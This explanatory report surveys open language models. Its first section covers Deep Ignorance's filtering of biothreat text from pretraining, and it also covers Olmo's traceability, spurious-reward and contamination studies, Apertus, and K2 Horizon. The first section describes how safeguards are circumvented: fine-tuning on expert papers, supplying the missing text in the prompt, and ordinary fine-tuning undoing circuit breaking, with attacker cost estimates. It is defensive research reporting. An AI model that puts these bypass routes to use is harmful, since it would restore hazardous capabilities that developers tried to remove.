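Filtering took little compute compared with training. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Running the full three-step filter on all the text would add 0.83 percent to that, and the version used for the weak filter added 0.61 percent. About two-thirds of the 0.83 percent came from using Llama to write and label examples for the classifier, a step that a developer need not repeat for a larger model. The project's main expense was training the models to compare, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs.

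EleutherAI has released 18 models from the project, with 101 checkpoints from the first stage of training and 11 from the second. As a precaution, the team did not release its dataset of filtered text.

### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, when random guessing should score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, in which a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both versions, alongside results on tests of general ability.

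| Model | Threat-related, multiple choice | Threat-related, answers judged separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version, but on the multiple-choice version they still had about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have kept some of the knowledge or used shortcuts that the team missed.

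The strong filter lowered the average score on general ability tests by half a point, and the score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points. The weak filter seems to have raised the average, but nearly all of the gain came from one reading test, LAMBADA. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team trained models further on unrelated exam questions, so filtering probably didn't cause the gain.

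We can't learn much from these tests about how much useful biology knowledge the models lack. The blocklist contained ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", and a model trained on little text about either could be a poor assistant to a doctor or a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

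### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning their models on the expert-selected papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice adjusting only a small add-on, which takes less compute. Attackers had usually been able to undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as models with the existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

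Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is stronger than the results support. The attack used only 0.06 percent as much text as the original training, and the paper says that 10,000 steps is not very many.

The attack was also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. But part of that money paid for writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. It's unclear how much a less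 careful collection would cost, or how well it would work.

A simpler way around the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. The team had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the filtered models were given the relevant abstract with each question, they answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

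O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply for small models like theirs, but it is less reassuring for a frontier model that can search for documents itself, combine dozens of them and explain the difficult parts. But the same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because a company could filter the training text and give only vetted scientists access to a database of sensitive material.

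Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. The team tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier to get it to behave badly by putting examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, while precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents. If they are right, filtering won't do much to prevent deception or other bad behaviour that doesn't depend on specialist knowledge.

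### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

The Deep Ignorance models were weak even for their size. The unfiltered model scored 53 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Grok 4 took roughly 16,000 times as much compute to train as a Deep Ignorance model. In general, results from small models may not hold for large ones, but several studies have now tested how the effects of filtering change with scale.

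Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical words and phrases instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was also more effective in larger protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They cite *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) for the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

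Filtered models can still improve with size even as the gap grows. In one of the tests on viral proteins by Maiwald and colleagues, the correlation score rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, and by 0.071 across the filtered ones. A large enough filtered model might therefore score higher than a small unfiltered one. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip through the filter could matter more.

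The evidence on fine-tuning attacks is less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues restored what filtering had removed from their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, for under $80 of computing. The cost of the attack rose from roughly 0.1 percent of the training cost at 150 million parameters to roughly 0.3 percent at 3 billion. Even if the proportion rose no further, attacking a model as large as Grok 4 would cost several million dollars, which would stop most people but not a government. However, Rathi and Radford found that the proportion fell as their language models grew, and either trend could change in much larger models. An attacker also may not need to restore everything that filtering removed.

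Companies already filter their training text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Anthropic in which they removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, the models' lead over guessing fell by 33 percent, with no loss of useful abilities. Their raw accuracy fell only from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, according to an unofficial summary of the paper.

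Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, left many viral sequences out of their training data. These examples show that filtering is practical in real products, but not how well it protects them. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result.

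Anthropic is also working on GRAM, an alternative to filtering, but has not tested it at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate them. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining for Deep Ignorance, has since written that filtering is not enough by itself, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

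Filtering will probably still make larger models worse at recalling specific facts but protect the public less, because a frontier model depends less on recall when it can look things up and reason from what it finds. Filtering is worth its small cost, especially for open-weight models, whose developers have no other safeguard that lasts as long. But it can't justify releasing a model that would be dangerous if it had access to a search engine.

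A direct test would require two frontier models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered, which no publicly accountable laboratory can afford. Deep Ignorance ran a smaller version, and Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for it, told Fortune that such work is rare in public research because it takes so much money and time. Companies "could absolutely do this," she said, "and who knows if they do it."

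## Olmo: an open model whose training can be traced

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, builds Olmo, a family of fully open models. EleutherAI designed Pythia purely for experiments, but Olmo also has to be good enough for people to use, and Ai2 measures it against companies' open-weight models. Ai2 has shown that a nonprofit can build a competitive model of moderate size, but in 2026 it lost several of the people who led that work.

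### What Ai2 released

The first Olmo models came out in February 2024 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. *OLMo* (2024) describes the release, which already included training data, code, checkpoints and logs. Olmo 3 followed on 20 November 2025, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, set out four stages of training:

1. In pretraining, the models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other text.
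2. In midtraining, they learned from another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, with many worked problems in mathematics and programming.
3. A further 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger, many from long documents, taught them to handle up to 65,000 tokens at once.
4. In post-training, Ai2 turned these base models into several variants. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero is for research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards some of its answers.

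Ai2 published the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. It also released the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it chose the pretraining text, so other researchers can make a different selection and compare the results. Those with little computing power can use a sample of 150 billion tokens.

Ai2 reported in October 2026 that Google had recreated the training run of the 7-billion-parameter model on Google's own chips. This is good evidence that the release was complete, because nobody can repeat a training run if an important ingredient is missing.

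Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of thumb for training compute. That is a sixth of the compute for Apertus and about 1/470 of the estimate for Grok 4. Olmo 3 is therefore far below the frontier in scale, and Ai2 compares it with models of similar size.

### How Olmo 3 compares with open-weight models

Ai2 updated the larger models on 12 December 2025. The table uses results from Ettinger and colleagues to compare the updated reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with three open-weight models from companies. Scores are percentages.

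| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 56.3 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 24.8 | 69.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v3) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 79.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 23.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
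| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 61.8 |

Olmo beat Qwen 3 32B on seven of the 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues report and lost on the other nine. It was trained on about a sixth as much text, which may be why it trails by ten points on the science questions. Olmo's large lead over Gemma 3 is less impressive because Gemma 3 doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. An earlier Olmo of the same size, which also wasn't trained to reason this way, scored only 0.9 percent on AIME 2025.

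Ai2 ran these tests itself, and a developer can end up tuning a model to the tests it uses. To guard against this for the base model, Ettinger and colleagues held back four tests until Olmo 3 was finished. The 32-billion-parameter base model was 2.8 points behind Qwen 2.5 32B on the mathematics tests used in development and 11.1 points behind on the mathematics test they had held back. In programming, the gap grew from 8.6 to 18.5 points.

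This looks like a warning sign, though Qwen 2.5 may just be unusually strong on those two tests. Olmo did no worse against Gemma 3 on the new tests than on the old ones, and in programming it moved from slightly behind to slightly ahead. The comparison with Qwen depends a lot on the choice of tests.

### Matching an answer to the training text

Ai2's website has a tool called OlmoTrace that highlights phrases in a model's answer and shows where the same words occur in the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works for Olmo 2, whose largest version was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

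Ai2 indexes the training data in advance because reading all of it for every answer would take far too long. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the answer, it finds where the rest of the answer would fall in the sorted list. The longest match is next to that place, so one search is enough to find it.

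Most of these matches are common, uninformative phrases. OlmoTrace therefore keeps only those with the least likely combinations of tokens, about one match for every 20 tokens in the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely they fit the user's question and the answer as a whole. On average, this took 4.5 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens.

In one example, Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OlmoTrace found the same words on web pages in the training data. In another, Olmo solved a competition problem, and one step of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data.

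A match proves that the model was trained on those words. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model might have written the same sentence after learning the fact elsewhere, and the training data contains plenty of mistakes. The documents also may not be very relevant. When an expert rated their relevance from 0 to 3 for an early version of the tool, the top-ranked document scored 1.9 on average.

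The absence of a match proves even less, because OlmoTrace can't recognise paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the match, so for passages longer than 15 tokens, OlmoTrace ranked the true source first far less often than a rival method did.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to study how Olmo 2 answers moral questions in several languages. Little of the model's output matched its training data exactly. Of the matching words, 86 percent were in the model's preliminary reasoning and about 1 percent in its final decisions. So the model wasn't simply copying its verdicts, but the matches don't show which documents shaped them.

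Ai2 promises in its release announcement, *Olmo 3*, that users can trace the model's behaviours "back to the data and training decisions that produced them". OlmoTrace alone can only identify documents that may have influenced a behaviour. To find out whether they did, a researcher has to retrain the model without them.

### How random rewards seemed to teach mathematics

Open training data can also help explain a puzzling result. In June 2025, researchers at the University of Washington, Ai2 and Berkeley found that a model could get much better at a mathematics test even when they rewarded its answers at random.

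In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that initially solved 49.4 percent of the problems in the MATH-500 test. The table shows how much it improved after 300 training steps.

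| What the program rewarded | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen by a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Unlike Qwen, Olmo 2 improved substantially only when the rewards were correct, and Llama often got worse under random ones. This was awkward for other researchers, many of whom had tested new training methods only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that had worked well on Qwen, and neither improved most other models much.

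One explanation is that training reinforced the model's useful habit of writing Python code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run it. It got about 61 percent of those answers right, compared with about a third of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90 percent of its answers. Shao and colleagues also made the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python. This alone raised its score by 15 points, but the same instruction lowered the scores of Olmo 2 and Llama.

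Random rewards should favour and penalise each kind of answer equally often, so it is still odd that they could strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in the training method that restricts how far a token's probability can move in one round.

If the limit is 20 percent and a token's probability rises by chance from 1 percent to above 1.2 percent, the program ignores further rewards for it but still counts penalties, so the token tends to fall back. A token with a probability of 90 percent would reach its limit only at 108 percent, which is impossible. The limit therefore never stops it from rising, and the model gradually does more of what it already did most.

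When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores, which rose or fell by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In February 2026, they revised the paper to make clipping the main explanation.

### Whether Qwen had seen the test

A simpler possible explanation was contamination, meaning that Qwen might have been trained on the problems and solutions in MATH-500, which are public. Random rewards might then have made the model better at recalling the answers rather than better at mathematics. One of Shao and colleagues' own results was consistent with this. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME competition by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the incorrect, random and other weak rewards changed its score by between −0.4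 and 4.5 points.

Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so outsiders couldn't search it for the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for signs of memorisation by giving models the first 60 percent of each problem and checking whether they could reproduce the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
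| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. In one case, Wu and colleagues showed a Qwen model only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having seen the problem before.

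Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The team concluded that contamination, not mathematical skill, explained the earlier gains.

There is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, but weaker evidence that this explains the effect of random rewards. Long sums are quite different from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found similar effects on reasoning tests with no sign of contamination, provided the model was already good at the task. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also argues that random rewards can help a model that hasn't seen the test.

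Qwen's score may have risen partly for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score, so some of the improvement came from adapting to the format. Shao and colleagues raised the score just by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt.

### Testing the explanation on known data

Researchers using Olmo 3 knew what data it had been trained on. Ettinger and colleagues collected 13,300 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and removed any that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining text or with the tests. They trained the base model on these problems with correct rewards, and its scores on the AIME competitions rose sharply. When they repeated the training with random rewards, scores on every test stayed about the same or fell.

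Ettinger and colleagues take this as evidence that they had removed the test problems from Olmo's training data. They reason that random rewards should have led the model to produce the answers if it had memorised them.

The result fits the contamination theory but doesn't prove it. Olmo 2 hadn't benefited from random rewards either, which Shao and colleagues attributed to its lack of a useful coding habit. Olmo 3 might have failed to improve for the same reason, in which case the experiment is weak evidence that its data was clean. The two papers also share several authors, so this wasn't an independent check. Ettinger and colleagues provided better evidence by searching for overlaps directly. They released both the text and the search program, so anyone can repeat the search.

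Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by contaminating Olmo on purpose. They would make two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model as it was before midtraining, add the test problems and answers to the midtraining text of only one, and then train both with random rewards. If only the contaminated copy improved, memorisation would be the likely cause. At the speed and price that Ettinger and colleagues report, midtraining each copy would cost about $7,000, plus the cost of the reinforcement learning.

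*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train checkpoints from different stages of Olmo 2's development. One checkpoint changed more than another even when both were trained on identical answers and rewards. Another test replaced the problems with meaningless strings of tokens, and the results depended heavily on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that the prompt brings out a useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to strengthen it.

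*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still treats the cause as an open question. It notes that the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But the studies agree that almost any reward can look useful if the test is older than the model.

The same problem affects safety testing. If a model has seen the questions in a safety test, a good score may only show that it remembers the expected answers. Researchers have tried to build detectors for this, and fully open models let them check whether the detectors work. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested one on Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, using problems known to be in both models' training data. All four of the detector's measures flagged Olmo 3 with high confidence, but two gave less confident results for Olmo 2. With a closed model, nobody outside the company would know which results were right.

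### What it costs to keep a nonprofit builder going

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the original Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million, assuming 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per chip per hour. The December update took another 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000 at the same rate. These figures leave out salaries and most of the experiments Ai2 ran on smaller models to work out how to train the large one, so the full cost of Olmo 3 was certainly much higher.

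The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia support this work through OMAI, a five-year, $152 million project that Hanna Hajishirzi led at Ai2. That averages about $30 million a year, which could in principle pay for 11 final training runs like Olmo 3's but is far less than a single leading model costs. Ai2 therefore depends partly on funding from Nvidia, which sells the chips Ai2 uses.

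In March 2026, Microsoft hired Hajishirzi, along with Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Ranjay Krishna, who led its work on models that handle both images and text. They joined Mustafa Suleyman's superintelligence team and kept their university posts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Farhadi became a corporate vice president, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. 陳 reported on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 that Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, was also leaving for Microsoft. A week earlier, Hajishirzi had discussed the future of open-source AI with Nvidia's chief executive at Nvidia's annual conference.

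Money was part of the reason. Ai2 had relied on Allen's company and later his estate, but its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under his instructions. According to The Decoder, citing the Seattle news site GeekWire, the foundation's chief executive, Lynda Stuart, prefers practical uses of AI to expensive research on frontier models. The foundation is replacing Ai2's annual funding with grants for particular proposals and expects to favour applications over open foundation models.

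This is a serious problem for an organisation that trains models from scratch. Ai2 has to keep engineers and chips available for years, and much of the work is experiments that may fail. A grant for a particular scientific tool is easier to justify to a funder, but it may not pay for the next base model. 陳 reports that Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, acknowledged that a nonprofit struggles to compete on charitable money when companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model.

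Hilf's argument is convincing for frontier models but less so for Olmo, which has been useful to researchers without being close to the frontier. The departures may matter more, because without experienced people Ai2 would struggle to train even a moderate-sized model well. As a nonprofit, Ai2 has no shareholders, but the foundation's decision shows that a change of priorities at one large funder can still put its main research programme at risk.

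### Whether Ai2 still trains models from scratch

Some reports in March treated the departures as the end of Olmo. 陳 wrote that Ai2 had sharply cut its spending on open models, including Olmo, and that nearly the whole core team had gone to Microsoft. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, promised to continue the work with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, but that didn't necessarily mean Ai2 would train another large model from scratch.

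On 9 October 2026, Ai2 announced that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training". The new model processes text by combining attention, which can look back at specific details, with recurrence, which keeps a compact running summary. It is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token to save computation.

Ai2 had tested the first of these ideas on a smaller model, Olmo Hybrid, which matched Olmo 3 7B's score on MMLU after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. For the second, Ai2 has released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models. The announcement gives no size, budget or release date for the new Olmo, so it's unclear whether Ai2 can keep up with companies' open-weight models as it did in 2025.

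Ai2 also began a week of four releases on 30 November 2026, which didn't include the new Olmo. The first was Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 presents it as an up-to-date counterpart to Pythia, with a shared design, checkpoints from throughout training and the code to continue training from any of them. Research with models this small could continue even if a funder were reluctant to pay for large ones.

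The next day, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that searches for documents and writes research reports. To train it, Ai2 built a simulated search engine from web pages it had collected in advance. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that searches cost $17.52 in one experiment with the simulation, compared with $4,548 on the live web, and that the model beat every other open research agent on nine of ten tests. DR Tulu 2 is closer to the practical tools that the foundation prefers, but Ai2 also released its weights, training environments and code, so other researchers can study how it learned to search.

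## Apertus and K2 Horizon: open models built with state backing

Governments can also fund open models, so their builders don't have to depend on a single foundation as Ai2 does. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have each backed a family of models released with weights, code, checkpoints and much of the training data. Swiss voters elect the parliament that funds the universities behind Apertus, while the UAE, which backed K2 Horizon, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. This difference matters because publishing a model's components isn't enough to make its builder accountable.

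### Who built Apertus, and with what money

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English. The team trained the models on Alps, CSCS's supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 graphics chips at a time.

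Most of the money is public and comes through the universities' budgets and their use of Alps. The website of the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, also lists the telecoms company Swisscom as a strategic partner, but there is no budget on its home page. At the cost per computing operation that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3, training the larger Apertus model on rented chips would have cost about $16 million, excluding salaries. This is a rough guide at best, since CSCS owns its chips.

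### Opt-outs and personal data

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page. Blocking AI companies today therefore doesn't affect the copies already in public datasets, some of which date from 2013.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the newer instructions to the older copies:

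1. They ranked websites by how much text each had contributed to two large public datasets, and took the top million English sites and the top million others.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and looked for rules aimed at AI crawlers.
3. They deleted whatever those rules now blocked from all their data, including pages collected as early as 2013.

This removed an estimated 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones, a small enough loss that other developers would struggle to call the method impractical.

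The method still leaves in a lot of unwanted text. The team treated a site's text as usable if it couldn't find a robots.txt file, even if the site had since gone offline. It never checked smaller sites outside the two lists, and an owner who opted out in February 2025 was too late. Only the person who runs a website can opt out, and that person often didn't write the text, so a novelist can't use robots.txt to exclude a book that appears on someone else's site.

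Personal data is less well protected. A program replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in the international IBAN format with markers, since it could recognise their fixed patterns. Names, home addresses and medical histories have no such pattern, so they stayed in the data. The team did not run the program on mathematics and code, where ordinary strings of characters too often look like personal data.

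### Stopping the model from reciting its training text

A developer may not want a model to repeat a text word for word, even with permission to use it. To discourage this, the Apertus team used a method called the Goldfish objective. Ordinary training adjusts the model to predict every token of a passage, but the Goldfish objective skips about one token in 50. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them. If it begins to reproduce the passage, it may generate a wrong token at one of these gaps, and the text that follows will then usually diverge from the original.

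The gaps have to fall in the same places every time the passage appears, or the model would learn the missing tokens from a later copy. The program places each gap using a calculation on the 50 tokens just before it, which gives the same result for every identical copy.

To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, in the training text between 1 and 128 times each. They gave the finished models the opening of each passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original. They scored each pair by the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, as a share of the length. Two unrelated book passages score about 0.18, because they share many common words.

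The larger model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. In this test the model always produced its most likely next token, which made it fall into repetitive loops, and a looping model would score low even if it had memorised the book. The team therefore repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The text became as varied as normal writing, but the scores still barely rose, from 0.175 to 0.180.

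The method did not stop the model from reproducing 22 of the 10,672 passages with scores of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works, with line breaks in different places. A single extra line break changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so the model eventually trains on every token in one copy or another.

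Twenty-two is a small number, but the pattern matters because song lyrics and syndicated news stories also circulate in many slightly different copies. Unlike Shakespeare's works, many of these have copyright owners who might sue. Old books that appear only once or twice elsewhere on the web are an easier case. The test also covers only word-for-word copying, so a model that can't recite an article about someone's illness could still have learned that the person was ill.

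### Apertus after a year

Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and said it failed at basic questions, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* A year later, it had passed four million downloads. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred adapted versions. The deployment count is a better measure of use than the download count because automated systems can download a model repeatedly.

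The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and would rather not send them to a foreign company. In Basel, the online newspaper Bajour runs the model on its own machines to draft its newsletter and to search cantonal parliament debates for politicians who have changed their positions, DCOD reports. AI Singapore, which built a version for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus partly because it could find out exactly what data the model was trained on.

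The complaints about quality had some basis. In the team's own tests, the larger model answered 69.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, compared with 87.5 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On competition mathematics, it scored 30.8 percent, compared with Llama's 60.3 percent. It did better at what the team had built it for, beating Llama at translating to and from Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.

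Leslie Teo of AI Singapore attributes part of the gap to openness, since a developer who publishes everything can't use some data. But this can't be the main reason, because Olmo 2 32B, also fully open, scored 77.9 percent on MMLU and 44.3 percent on the mathematics test in the same comparison, with less than half as many parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that Apertus, unlike most of the other models, hadn't received reinforcement learning, which is known to improve mathematics and coding. They also write that a tight schedule kept them from properly working out how fast the model should learn.

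Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can process images and sound and accepts four times as much text at once. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in a search tool for residents' questions and found its answers more useful than the first version's and more likely to indicate when information was missing. But they still departed from their sources more than commercial models' answers did, and Liip hasn't used version 1.5 for clients. Federico Magnolfi, whose company Artificialy uses and likes Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

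### What IFM released, and when

K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi set up in May 2025. IFM also has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris. On 3 September 2026 it released six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, a Reuters story, reports that IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said the release included weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

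Much of this was not yet available when Cornelißen (2026) checked the claim the next day in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German website KIberblick. For the largest model, IFM had published only the final weights and promised the rest later. The datasets that IFM linked to were locked. On its page for one of the mid-sized models, *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, IFM noted that even the final version was still to come. The checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter model were already public.

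IFM appears to have kept most of its promise within three months. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. Anyone can download the pretraining data directly. The Apertus team instead published programs that rebuild its training text from public sources, which takes users more work and may give a different result if a source changes.

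For the later stages of training, which taught the model to follow instructions and act on its own, IFM released the programs that generated the data but not the data itself. Outsiders could run the programs to produce similar examples, but they couldn't search the ones the model was trained on.

The other gap concerns where the text came from. Language models wrote about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens, often to show reasoning that people rarely put on the web. A researcher who traces a false claim to one of these synthetic documents cannot find out where the model that wrote it learned the claim if that model's training data is secret.

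### How much computing K2 Horizon took

IFM published the numbers needed to estimate training compute by rule of thumb. The largest model uses only 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375B | 23.6 | 17.0 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 32B | 32.2 | 23.8 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 36B | 4.7 | 23.8 | 6.7 × 10²³ |
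| 7B | 6.9 | 23.8 | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| 3.7B | 3.8 | 23.8 | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| 0.9B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 3.0 × 10²² |
| All six | | | 9.2 × 10²⁴ |

These estimates leave out post-training and the training that IFM discarded. The largest model was unstable, and engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pretraining. The estimates for all six models add up to slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a single model.

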